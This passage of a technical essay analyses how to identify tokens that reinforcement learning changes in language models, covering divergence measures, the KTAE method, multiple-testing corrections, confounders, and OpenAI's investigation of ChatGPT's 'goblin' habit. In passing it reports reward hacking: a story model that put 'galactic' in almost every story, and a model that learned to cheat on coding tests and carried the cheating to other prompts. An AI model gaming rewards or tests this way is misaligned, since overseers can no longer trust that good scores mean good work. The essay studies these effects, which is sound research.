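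For any base model and the model trained from it, the average shift at a prefix is never negative when tokens are drawn from the trained model's full distribution, because it equals the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model. When tokens are drawn from the base model, the average is never positive. The Qwen team's measurements in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* are consistent with these results. For three pairs of models, the histograms of KL divergence and entropy looked nearly the same whichever model had written the text, while the shifts had a long positive tail on the trained models' text and a long negative tail on the base models' text. The team presents this as evidence that the shift captures the direction of training. It does, but the same pattern would appear after any training that changed the probabilities, including training on random rewards.

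Tokens with large positive shifts in the trained model's text are ones that training has made the model more likely to write. Finding the tokens it has stopped writing requires the base model's text, where they still occur.

Some findings do not depend on which model's text is used. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared each model's top-ranked token on the base model's text. In four pairs of models, these tokens differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and where they differed, the trained model's token was on average about second in the base model's ranking. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that, on both models' text, KL divergence was largest at the opening of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards.

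A third option is to use text that neither model wrote. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave both models ordinary web pages. At each position, they listed the tokens from the whole vocabulary whose probability training had raised most, whether or not those tokens occurred there. They then counted how often each token was listed. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text, so this method can reveal a habit even when nobody knows which prompts bring it out. However, the results depend on which web pages are used. They found that a multilingual collection could reveal behaviours that depended on the language of the prompt.

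### How much training changed, and where

*Sparse but Critical*, published by the Qwen team in March 2026, has the most detailed measurements. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One used DAPO, which allows larger increases in probability than standard GRPO and does not penalise drift from a reference model. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits. Each trained model answered every problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. The team then computed the trained model's divergence from the base model at every position in these answers.

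The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The two models differ in more than their limits on increases in probability, so the team also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, twice with DAPO on the same data, changing only that limit. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but made the largest divergences larger.

These percentages are easy to over-interpret. In a 3,000-token answer, 17% is still about 500 positions. Much of a mathematical text also leaves little choice of next token. Any competent model will write "2" after "17 × 6 = 10", so a divergence near zero there is not evidence that training changed the model only slightly.

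Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, serves as a partial control. The Qwen team fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on 42,000 worked answers and found divergence at many more positions, spread across the whole response. The predictability of mathematical text therefore cannot be the only reason reinforcement learning seems to change so little. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the team measured each model on its own text. The fine-tuned model imitates the style of its examples, and the team notes that the base model may be unusually uncertain on such text. That uncertainty could explain some of the extra divergence.

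Under reinforcement learning, the average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The team links the start to the choice of an approach, and the end to the format of the final answer and the decision to stop. Individual answers vary a lot, and high divergence appears sporadically throughout them.

**Uncertain and confident positions.** SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an even closer link between shift and uncertainty on mathematics text in which the model always took its most probable token. The size of the shift and the entropy had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 10% of the tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total shift. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a token that already has a probability of 99% can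 rise by at most 0.01 in log-probability. It can fall much further, though, and under DAPO the Qwen team found high divergence at positions where the base model had been confident as well as where it had been uncertain. Searching only the high-entropy positions would miss the changes at confident ones.

**Base-model ranking of promoted tokens.** Training could make a token common by promoting one that was already likely under the base model, or one that the base model would hardly ever have produced. The Qwen team compared the two models' rankings at positions with a divergence above 0.1. The trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions under DAPO, and over 90% under SimpleRL. At about 30% of them, both models ranked the same token first, so training had changed that token's probability or how the rest was distributed among the alternatives.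 The trained model's top token had a base probability below 1% at only about 5% of the positions under DAPO, and at almost none under SimpleRL.

Reinforcement learning can do more than reorder the base model's top candidates, and how far the trained model's candidates overlap with them depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same threshold of 0.1 to a different method, RLRT. At the divergent positions, the top 20 candidates of the trained and base models overlapped by only about half. RLRT also made tokens with a base probability below 0.1% the first choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

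### Why a ranking by word misleads

A word can appear often at high-divergence positions even if divergence is low at most of its occurrences, so a list of the words at those positions doesn't reliably show which words training changed. The Qwen team made such a list for DAPO, and "the" was among the most frequent entries. When they checked every occurrence of "the" in the answers, divergence was low at the overwhelming majority of them.

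"The" is on the list mainly because it is so common. Suppose "the" occurs 10,000 times in a set of answers, with 3% of its occurrences at divergent positions, while "alternatively" occurs 100 times, with 60% at divergent positions. Ranking by count puts "the" first, with 300 divergent occurrences against 60, while ranking by rate puts "alternatively" first. The rate is the better guide to which words are associated with change, but it averages over all of a word's occurrences, and the same word can occur both where the models agree and where they don't.

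Lists of high-divergence words can also include words that training made less likely, because divergence measures how much the whole distribution changed at a position, not whether the sampled token became more likely. Suppose training raises "wait" from 10% to 60% at some position and lowers "the" from 70% to 30%. The model will still write "the" there 30% of the time, and each occurrence will add "the" to the list. The signed shift avoids this mistake because it is negative for "the" and positive for "wait".

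Ranking by signed shift produces more suggestive words. In the trained models' answers, the Qwen team found "wait", "think" and "step" near the top, along with verbs such as "combine", "break" and "simplify". The team suggests that the models have learned to reason more effectively. These models do solve more problems than their base models, but the list does not show that these words are the reason, because a model that had only picked up the style of careful reasoning would produce a similar list.

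### From change to cause

All of these measures compare probabilities or counts of words, and none of them uses the reward. If two training runs with different rewards ended in the same model, every shift, divergence and entropy would be identical, so we cannot tell from these measures alone which reward made a word common, or whether any reward did.

Comparing more stages of training narrows down the cause only a little. Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base by both supervised fine-tuning and learning from human preferences, so either could make a word more common in its output. The Olmo versions differ in their training data as well as their rewards. Boggia suspects human feedback behind "not X, but Y" but acknowledges that counts from people and finished models cannot establish the cause. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on tasks with checkable answers favours dense wording,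 and they tested this on a small model by adding a length penalty to its reward. They write that identifying the cause in frontier models would ideally mean studying those models during training.

A large shift in a token's probability does not show that the token affects the answer. If training replaces "thus" with "so" at the start of most sentences, the probabilities of both words shift a lot, but the mathematics may not improve. Conversely, a modest shift at the one point where the model chooses between two methods could decide whether the answer is right. The Qwen team then swapped tokens between the models and measured the effect on accuracy, and those experiments do provide evidence about generation.

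## Observation: which tokens occur in highly rewarded answers

The other common way to find important tokens uses the reward instead of the model's probabilities. Researchers sort the rollouts for a prompt into correct and incorrect sets and look for tokens that occur mostly in one set. This needs no second model or extra sampling, because GRPO already produces graded groups of rollouts.

### KTAE: scoring tokens by association

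The clearest algorithm of this kind is key-token advantage estimation, which Sun, Yang and colleagues introduced in *KTAE* (2025). For every token that occurs anywhere in a group, it counts rollouts in a two-by-two table, known as a contingency table. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and that "ratio" occurs in 7 correct rollouts and 2 incorrect ones:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
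| With "ratio" | a = 7 | b = 2 |
| Without "ratio" | c = 1 | d = 6 |

The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is the probability of a split at least this favourable to the word if the token and correctness were unrelated. The test holds the totals fixed at 9 rollouts containing "ratio" and 8 correct rollouts. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 rollouts are correct, all equally likely if there is no relation. In 36 × 7 = 252 of them, exactly 7 of the correct rollouts contain "ratio", and in 9 of them all 8 do. The p-value is therefore 261 / 12,870, or about 0.02.

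KTAE's formula uses only the probability of the observed table, P = 252 / 12,870 = 0.0196. It turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

F = e^(−2P), or 0 if P = 1.

A second measure of strength is information gain (IG), the entropy of correctness minus the average entropy that remains once we know whether the token is present. In the example, it is 0.31 bits out of a possible 1.

Neither measure shows whether the token goes with success or with failure, so KTAE also calculates a direction:

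D = arcsin √(a / (a + c)) − arcsin √(b / (b + d)) + h₃ × (T₁ / T₀ − T₀ / T₁).

The first two terms compare the share of correct rollouts that contain the token with the share of incorrect ones. T₁ and T₀ measure how often the token occurs in the correct and incorrect rollouts, with a partial adjustment for length and with less weight for each further repetition. The token's final advantage is

rollout advantage + sigmoid[(h₁ × F + h₂ × IG) × D] − 0.5,

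where the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues set h₁ and h₃ to 1 and h₂ to 2. If "ratio" occurs once in each rollout that contains it, and all the rollouts are equally long, the adjustment is +0.43. The word's advantage rises from 1 to 1.43 in the correct rollouts and from −1 to −0.57 in the incorrect ones.

Every occurrence of a token in the group gets the same adjustment, whatever the prefix, so a "7" in a wrong calculation is adjusted as much as a "7" in a right one. A token that occurs in all 16 rollouts gets no adjustment, even if it appears far more often in the correct ones, because F and IG are both zero. Since the adjustment is smaller than 0.5, it can reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage only when a large majority of the group has the same outcome. For a correct rollout, more than 80% of the group must be correct.

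Sun and colleagues trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on groups of 16 rollouts and tested them on five benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy, 1.5B model | Average accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KTAE | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| DAPO | 41.2% | 51.7% |
| DAPO with KTAE | 43.4% | 52.5% |

Answers also became 5% to 13% shorter on average. The accuracy gains are small for tests of this size. The smaller model trained with GRPO gained 1.1 points on average, which includes a rise of 10 points on the 2024 AIME (three problems out of 30) and a fall of almost 11 points on another competition benchmark.

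Better accuracy also would not show that KTAE's scores measure what each token contributed. Li and colleagues trained the 7B model to within half a point of KTAE using quite different scores, based on blanking out tokens. Some of KTAE's apparent successes also follow from how rollouts are graded. Sun and colleagues show rollouts that reached the right answer, then rambled on and received no reward. They count it in KTAE's favour that it gives positive values to the part containing the answer, but the tokens of the right answer occur in every correct rollout by definition, because the grader checks the final answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that even human experts would find it hard to say whether a single token decided the outcome.

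### Testing 500 tokens at once

A p-value of 0.02 is much weaker evidence for a token that an algorithm found by searching than for one chosen in advance. If a group's rollouts contain 500 different tokens and none is related to correctness, up to about 500 × 0.02 = 10 will still reach 0.02 by chance. The number is usually lower because some tokens cannot reach that threshold. For example, a token that occurs in only 4 of the 16 rollouts has a p-value of 0.038 even if all four are correct. The tokens that do reach it by chance may also appear in clusters, since words such as "ratio" and "proportion" tend to occur in the same rollouts.

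KTAE doesn't use a significance threshold, so it gives weight to chance associations too. A token in 5 correct and 3 incorrect rollouts gets an adjustment of about +0.10 under the same assumptions as before, even though that split would be unsurprising for an unrelated token. Such errors may largely cancel over many groups, but they don't cancel in a list of "key tokens" from one group.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 tokens and an overall error rate of 5%, each token needs a p-value below 0.0001. With 16 rollouts, 8 of them correct, a token meets this threshold only if it appears in every correct rollout and no incorrect one, which gives a p-value of 1 / 12,870, or 0.00008. One exception on either side raises the p-value to 0.0007, which is too high. With 650 tokens, even 0.00008 would be too high. A single group is therefore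 too small to establish much about any token, except perhaps the right answer itself.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the p-values and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. If the researcher tolerates 10% false findings, "ratio" would pass only if at least 102 of the 500 tokens had p-values at or below its own.

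Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, encountered this problem with real tokens. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one, then banned 200 tokens one at a time to see whether accuracy changed. This tests the effect of a ban rather than an association with reward, but the same arithmetic applies. At a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of the 200 bans would be expected to appear to matter by chance. Seven did on a mathematics benchmark and three on a test of following instructions. No token appeared on both lists, and none remained significant after either correction.

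Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the individual tokens only as candidates. They still argue that some of the effects are real, because all ten bans lowered accuracy, and ten chance results would all point the same way only about 0.2% of the time. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but on each benchmark they compared every ban with the same baseline score. If that baseline happened to be a little too high, it would have made all the bans on that benchmark look harmful.

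Choosing tokens on one set of prompts and testing them on another is a more informative check. If 20 tokens pass the first screen, Bonferroni's threshold for the second is 0.0025 instead of 0.0001. The new prompts also give a fairer estimate of each association's size, because chance tends to inflate the associations that look strongest in a search. All answers to a prompt should go in the same set, since "ratio" may be associated with success on one problem only because that problem is about ratios. When combining prompts, the analyst should keep a separate table for each one, as the Mantel–Haenszel test used in epidemiology does.

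Checking a correlation on held-out prompts guards only against chance. If "wait" is correlated with failure because models write it after making mistakes, the correlation will also appear on new prompts.

### Confounders and the comparisons that remove them

Researchers can control for confounders by comparing rollouts that are alike in some respect. The table lists five confounders and what happens to each under three kinds of comparison.

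| Confounder | Same prompt | Same prompt, similar length | Same prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt difficulty | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Topic | Removed, except for the choice of method | Removed, except for the choice of method | Removed |
| Answer length | Remains | Removed, perhaps with part of the token's effect | Removed |
| Position | Remains | Partly removed | Removed |
| State of the reasoning | Remains | Remains | Removed |

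**Prompt difficulty.** *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of answers containing each word with the average for the same benchmark, using the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Answers containing words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were less accurate than average. These words are useful warning signs, but a hard question can produce both the word and the error. On a mathematics benchmark where the models were right about 70% of the time, the median answer hedged in roughly one sentence in ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test where they were right about 9% of the time, the median answer hedged in one sentence in five.

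The remedy is to compare answers to the same question, as GRPO does. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers to each question from each of ten models, then subtracted the question's average from both the feature and the correctness of each answer. On a given question, most models were right more often when they spent a smaller share of their reasoning on reviewing earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. As in GRPO, questions on which all 16 answers are right or all are wrong contribute nothing, so the results describe questions of intermediate difficulty for the model.

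A word can be associated with accuracy because of the question's topic. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that words such as "equation", "substitute" and "coefficient" went with higher accuracy. They call this an artefact because both models did better than average on the mathematical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem, but the answers may still use different methods. If one solution to a geometry problem uses coordinates and another uses similar triangles, "ratio" may only indicate the second method. KTAE compares rollouts for the same prompt, so differences in method remain one of its confounders.

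**Answer length.** A longer answer has more chances to contain any given token. A token with a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position occurs in 39% of 500-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers. Feng and colleagues found that longer answers to the same question were less often right for most models, so such a token would look harmful even if it had no effect. KTAE adjusts its frequency scores for length, but not its table of which answers contain the token. This could partly explain why KTAE shortens answers, because tokens that occur mainly in long, wrong answers get negative adjustments.

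Answer length also causes problems when researchers rank tokens from different answers together. Some training methods keep only the most uncertain tokens in a batch. *CreditFilter* (2026) points out that a long, uncertain, wrong answer can then keep most of its tokens while a confident, correct one loses all of them.

Comparing only answers of equal length may hide part of a token's effect, because the token may itself change the length. For example, if "wait" leads a model to recheck its work, the answer gets longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity for whole answers, where extra length may reflect a hard question or may introduce errors. Matching on the number of tokens before the word is safer, because the word cannot have changed that number.

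Only long answers have tokens at late positions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 1,500 mathematics problems and stopped each answer at 512 tokens. Only 566 answers reached that point, and they came disproportionately from hard problems. A word that tends to occur late could therefore look harmful when answers to different problems are pooled. Other words could look helpful because of where they occur. "Therefore" often introduces a conclusion, so a rollout that never reaches one is less likely to contain it. Comparing rollouts of the same prompt at the same token position removes the selection by problem, but the rollouts may still be at different stages, with one finishing at token 400 while another is starting again.

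**The state of the reasoning** is the confounder in the earlier example of "wait", where an error makes both the word and a wrong answer more likely. If those 100 rollouts were treated as a single group, under the same assumptions about frequency and length, KTAE's formula would subtract about 0.15 from the word's advantage wherever it occurred, even though the word helped.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found a similar contrast in real models. They measured the average probability of various words at the start of each new paragraph. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" averaged 15.4% in correct answers and 25.8% in incorrect ones. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, "alternatively" averaged 7.8% in correct answers and 17.8% in incorrect ones. When they suppressed the group of words associated with wrong answers while the models wrote, accuracy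 fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the first model and from 74.7% to 70.1% in the second. Suppressing the group associated with right answers lowered accuracy less, by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

In both models, then, the words associated with wrong answers were collectively the more useful ones. In a third model, fine-tuned on only about 1,000 examples, accuracy instead rose slightly when Hwang and colleagues suppressed these words. Because they suppressed several words at once, the experiment doesn't show what any one word does, and they call for interventions on individual occurrences of "wait".

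### Comparing rollouts with the same prefix

Only the same-prefix comparison removes all five confounders. Lee and Tong (2025) based a training method on this comparison in *Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning*. The method estimates each token's advantage from the average rewards of rollouts that share its prefix.

However, matching rollouts are scarce. Lee and Tong sampled 50 per prompt, and most diverged near the start. If only one rollout has a given prefix, there is nothing to compare its next token with, and the estimated advantage is zero. *LEAF* (2026), which also groups finished rollouts by shared prefix, discards such cases. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) makes token-level corrections only where rollouts branch and otherwise uses GRPO's single advantage for the whole rollout.

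Lee and Tong returned to a random point in an earlier rollout and sampled 50 new continuations from there. On three-digit multiplication, a small model reached 70.0% accuracy with restarts from successful rollouts and 19.5% without restarts. On simple word problems, restarts made little difference.

Rollouts are already matched at the first token of an answer because they all share the prompt. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment that forced a model to begin with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. In the base version of Gemma 4, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth. In an instruction-tuned version, accuracy was nearly the same for all 20, even though almost all the probability was on one token, so a strong preference for a token does not necessarily mean that the alternatives are worse.

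### When an association is enough

A word can help predict errors whether it causes them or merely accompanies them. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME and discarded the 20% whose word probabilities looked least promising before taking a vote. This solved two more of the 30 problems than an ordinary majority vote with QwQ-32B, one more with the model fine-tuned on few examples, and no more with the distilled model. A developer could use such a signal to decide which answers to check, but training a model to avoid the words might remove the signal and leave the errors.

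Associations are also useful for choosing which tokens to test. Running an experiment on every token at every position would take far too much compute, whereas a table of counts takes little and can narrow thousands of tokens to a few dozen candidates. The comparison should at least be between answers to the same prompt, as in OpenAI's search for the source of "goblin". The list will still miss tokens if confounding hides their effects.

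Feng and colleagues studied abandoned branches of reasoning, a larger unit than the token. Within the same question, the share of reasoning steps in these branches was the best predictor of a wrong answer. They first used this share to pick one answer out of 64, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on the 2025 AIME. This shows only that the share predicts success, because choosing among finished answers doesn't change them, though the researchers present it as causal evidence. They then intervened on the reasoning itself by deleting failed branches that had led to incorrect answers, and accuracy rose substantially.

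## Case report: how OpenAI traced the word "goblin" to a reward

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) attributes the habit to a reward meant to encourage one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Outsiders can count words in a finished model's answers, but only the developer can look up the reward each answer received during training. The investigation had four steps, from counting the words to tracking them during training.

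### Rising counts

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI first checked how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common.

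The counts make it unlikely that the researcher had just seen a few odd answers by chance, but they provide little evidence about the cause. They are relative, so the words may still have been rare. They also compare live traffic before and after a release, and users' questions and the length of answers may have changed along with the model.

ChatGPT also used these words before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a linguist's search of old personal chats, which found "gremlin" in November 2024, from GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. One person's chats can't establish how often ChatGPT used these words, but they show that it was already writing them, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally.

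### One personality

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, the words became much more frequent, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All other responses together made up 97.5% of the total and contained 33.3% of the mentions. The mention rate under Nerdy was therefore

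(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate elsewhere.

The uneven use of these words doesn't quite rule out a broad internet trend, though OpenAI argues that such a trend would have spread more evenly. Ace Linguist connects the words with the slang of Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, and suspects that a casual register brings them out in ChatGPT. A model that had picked up the habit from such text would also use it mostly when asked to be playful. Differences between users may also contribute, since people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often, and answers about actual goblins count as mentions.

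The change over time is better evidence. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from a chart that OpenAI published. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain a 40-fold rise. Something about the model had probably changed, and the change showed most in the playful personalities.

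### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

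This is the same-prompt comparison from the previous section, with a reward for personality rather than correct answers. Because the prompt is held fixed, the comparison largely rules out the users' choice of topic as an explanation. It also shows that at least one reward in the training run was correlated with the use of those words.

The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it published neither the average difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time, and more datasets at the same percentage would make chance an even less likely explanation. However,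 the Nerdy reward stood out among an unstated number of rewards, and searching several makes a chance finding more likely. This worries me less because the cluster in the Nerdy personality was already a reason to suspect that reward.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several guesses that people made before OpenAI published its account. One was that the human raters whose judgements guide training liked goblins. The audit does not rule this out, because OpenAI has not said whether the Nerdy reward came from human preferences, a written rubric or something else.

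### Word or style

The audit does not control for the style of the answer. Suppose the reward is 0.8 for any playful answer and 0.4 for any plain one, whatever words they contain. Of 20 answers to one task, 10 are playful and 10 are plain, and "goblin" occurs in 5 of the playful ones and 1 of the plain ones. The six answers with the word then average 0.73 and the other 14 average 0.54. An audit would find a clear uplift for "goblin", even though replacing it with another word would not change any score.

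So the word itself may have added nothing to the reward, or it may have raised the reward indirectly by making answers seem more playful, if the grader rewards playfulness. OpenAI describes a reward for creature metaphors, which is broader than a reward for the single word and narrower than one for playfulness in general. This description explains the other tic words that the company later found (raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons) better than a reward for the string "goblin" would, although the audit covered only "goblin" and "gremlin".

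However, a shift towards playfulness could hardly account for the whole rise. In the example, "goblin" occurs in 30% of answers, and making every answer playful would raise this only to 50%. A change of style alone could multiply mentions by 40 only if answers in that style made up at most 2.5% of Nerdy's responses under GPT-5.2. That is quite possible for a style as narrow as whimsical creature metaphors, but hard to believe of playfulness, which the prompt required. The word must therefore have become more common within playful answers. The reward may have caused this directly, or the reuse of answers as training data may have.

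### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

A reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt doesn't obviously explain why the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. A rare word's rate would rise by the same proportion in both cases if training added the same amount to its log-probability everywhere.

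This weakens the idea that the model had learned a rule specific to the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training, but another reward or dataset in the same run could also have made the word more common under every prompt, which would produce the same two curves. The change was less even in ChatGPT itself, where mentions rose far more under Nerdy than under Friendly and fell under Professional. The other personalities' prompts may have suppressed the habit, or their rewards may have treated creature words differently.

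Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, under various system prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under a persona prompt alone, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others, averaged over three persona prompts. When the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training resulted in rates of 72.8% under the persona prompt and 68.0% under others. The earlier training alone had produced 46.4% under those other prompts, so the persona training added more than 20 points under prompts it had never used.

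A habit learned under one persona can thus stay with that persona or spread to others, depending on what the model learned before. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because supervised fine-tuning on goblin-filled answers is quite different from a reward that slightly favours them. In a separate experiment with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues studied a model that had learned a way of cheating on coding tests under a programmer prompt. They found that it cheated this way in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others.

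### The loop through training data

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop made the habit worse. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain "goblin", so the model uses the word more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in them. The next model therefore learns to use "goblin" even without further reward.

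Copying alone does not raise the rate, though. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and a new model perfectly imitates a random sample of them, 1% of its answers will mention goblins too. The rate grows if developers keep only highly scored answers and the scoring method rewards creature words, or if they train on answers written under the Nerdy prompt after removing that prompt. Suppose goblins occur in 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, and 2.5% of the training examples are Nerdy answers, with all system prompts removed. About 0.35% of the examples then mention goblins, so a model that imitates them will mention goblins about 3.5 times as often as before when it answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI has not described how it selected the answers or whether it kept their prompts.

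OpenAI's direct evidence for the loop comes from searching the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports the claim that the tic gets into the data, but doesn't show how much the data then changed the model. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or what share of them a model had written. Some mentions of creatures are also ordinary, as most uses of "frog" turned out to be.

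A word can also become overused without such a loop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a creative-writing model trained only on a reward model's scores.

The 2026 paper reports that by the end of training, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The same ambiguity arises, because the stories had also come to share a single theme.

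### What the remedies show

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. This changed which prompts users could choose but not the model's weights, so the drop doesn't show what taught the model the habit. If Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of all mentions, and its users moved to personalities that mentioned goblins at the average non-Nerdy rate, mentions would fall by about 66% whatever the cause.

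For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. These changes bear on the training question, but OpenAI made both and has reported no separate results for them, so even if the words disappeared completely, nobody could tell how much each change had contributed. Filtering would probably also reduce the words wherever they had come from.

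GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded. The Nerdy prompt was therefore not necessary for the habit. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training on goblin-filled examples would produce this rise. But GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways, and no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the suspected reward and data is available to compare it with.

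When OpenAI's staff saw the habit in Codex, they added an instruction to its system prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April. Such an instruction can hide a habit without removing it, so later counts from Codex are weak evidence about training. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, did not use the instruction and reported a rise in creature words in its traffic, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

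That post's author also tried to elicit mentions of goblins by asking each of five GPT models ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without the Codex instruction, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each and the newer models never did. The author took this as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause. But if a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers will contain no mention about 90% of the time. The author later added a link to OpenAI's account and accepted that the feedback explanation was right.

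### Tests that would separate word from style

An edited-pair test would give the Nerdy reward two versions of an answer that differ only in the creature words. Simply deleting the goblin would not be enough, since the answer might become less playful as well. The replacements have to separate the possible causes, as in this table of what each would predict:

| Edit to the answer | Reward favours "goblin" itself | Reward favours creature metaphors | Reward favours playfulness |
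|---|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" becomes "raccoon" | Score falls | No change | No change |
| The metaphor becomes an equally playful one without a creature | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| The goblin metaphor stays, but the rest becomes plain | No change | No change | Score falls |

People who do not know the scores would have to judge whether two metaphors are equally playful. A real reward could also favour all three things to some degree, and then how far each score falls would matter more than whether it falls.

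This test would answer the scoring question. To find out why the word became common, OpenAI would have to retrain the model from the same starting point, with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without the goblin examples in the fine-tuning data. Comparing the four combinations would show what each factor contributed and whether they reinforced each other. In a further run, OpenAI could compute the reward on a copy of each answer in which a program had replaced the creatures with equally playful alternatives. The word itself could then not affect the reward, so if it still spread, the cause would be either its association with the rewarded style or the data.

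As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published either kind of test or newer figures for the words. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they concern how the habit spreads rather than what the reward favoured.

A developer can compare training runs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a run that penalised words such as "wait" and "actually" with one that did not. Near the end of training, mathematics rollouts contained an average of 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without it. The difference per 1,000 characters was smaller, 0.21 against 0.75, because answers were also much shorter with the penalty. The comparison shows that a reward can suppress listed words. To explain the goblins, OpenAI would need to train a model without the suspected reward and see whether they still appeared.

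## Case report: strange words in the reasoning of OpenAI models

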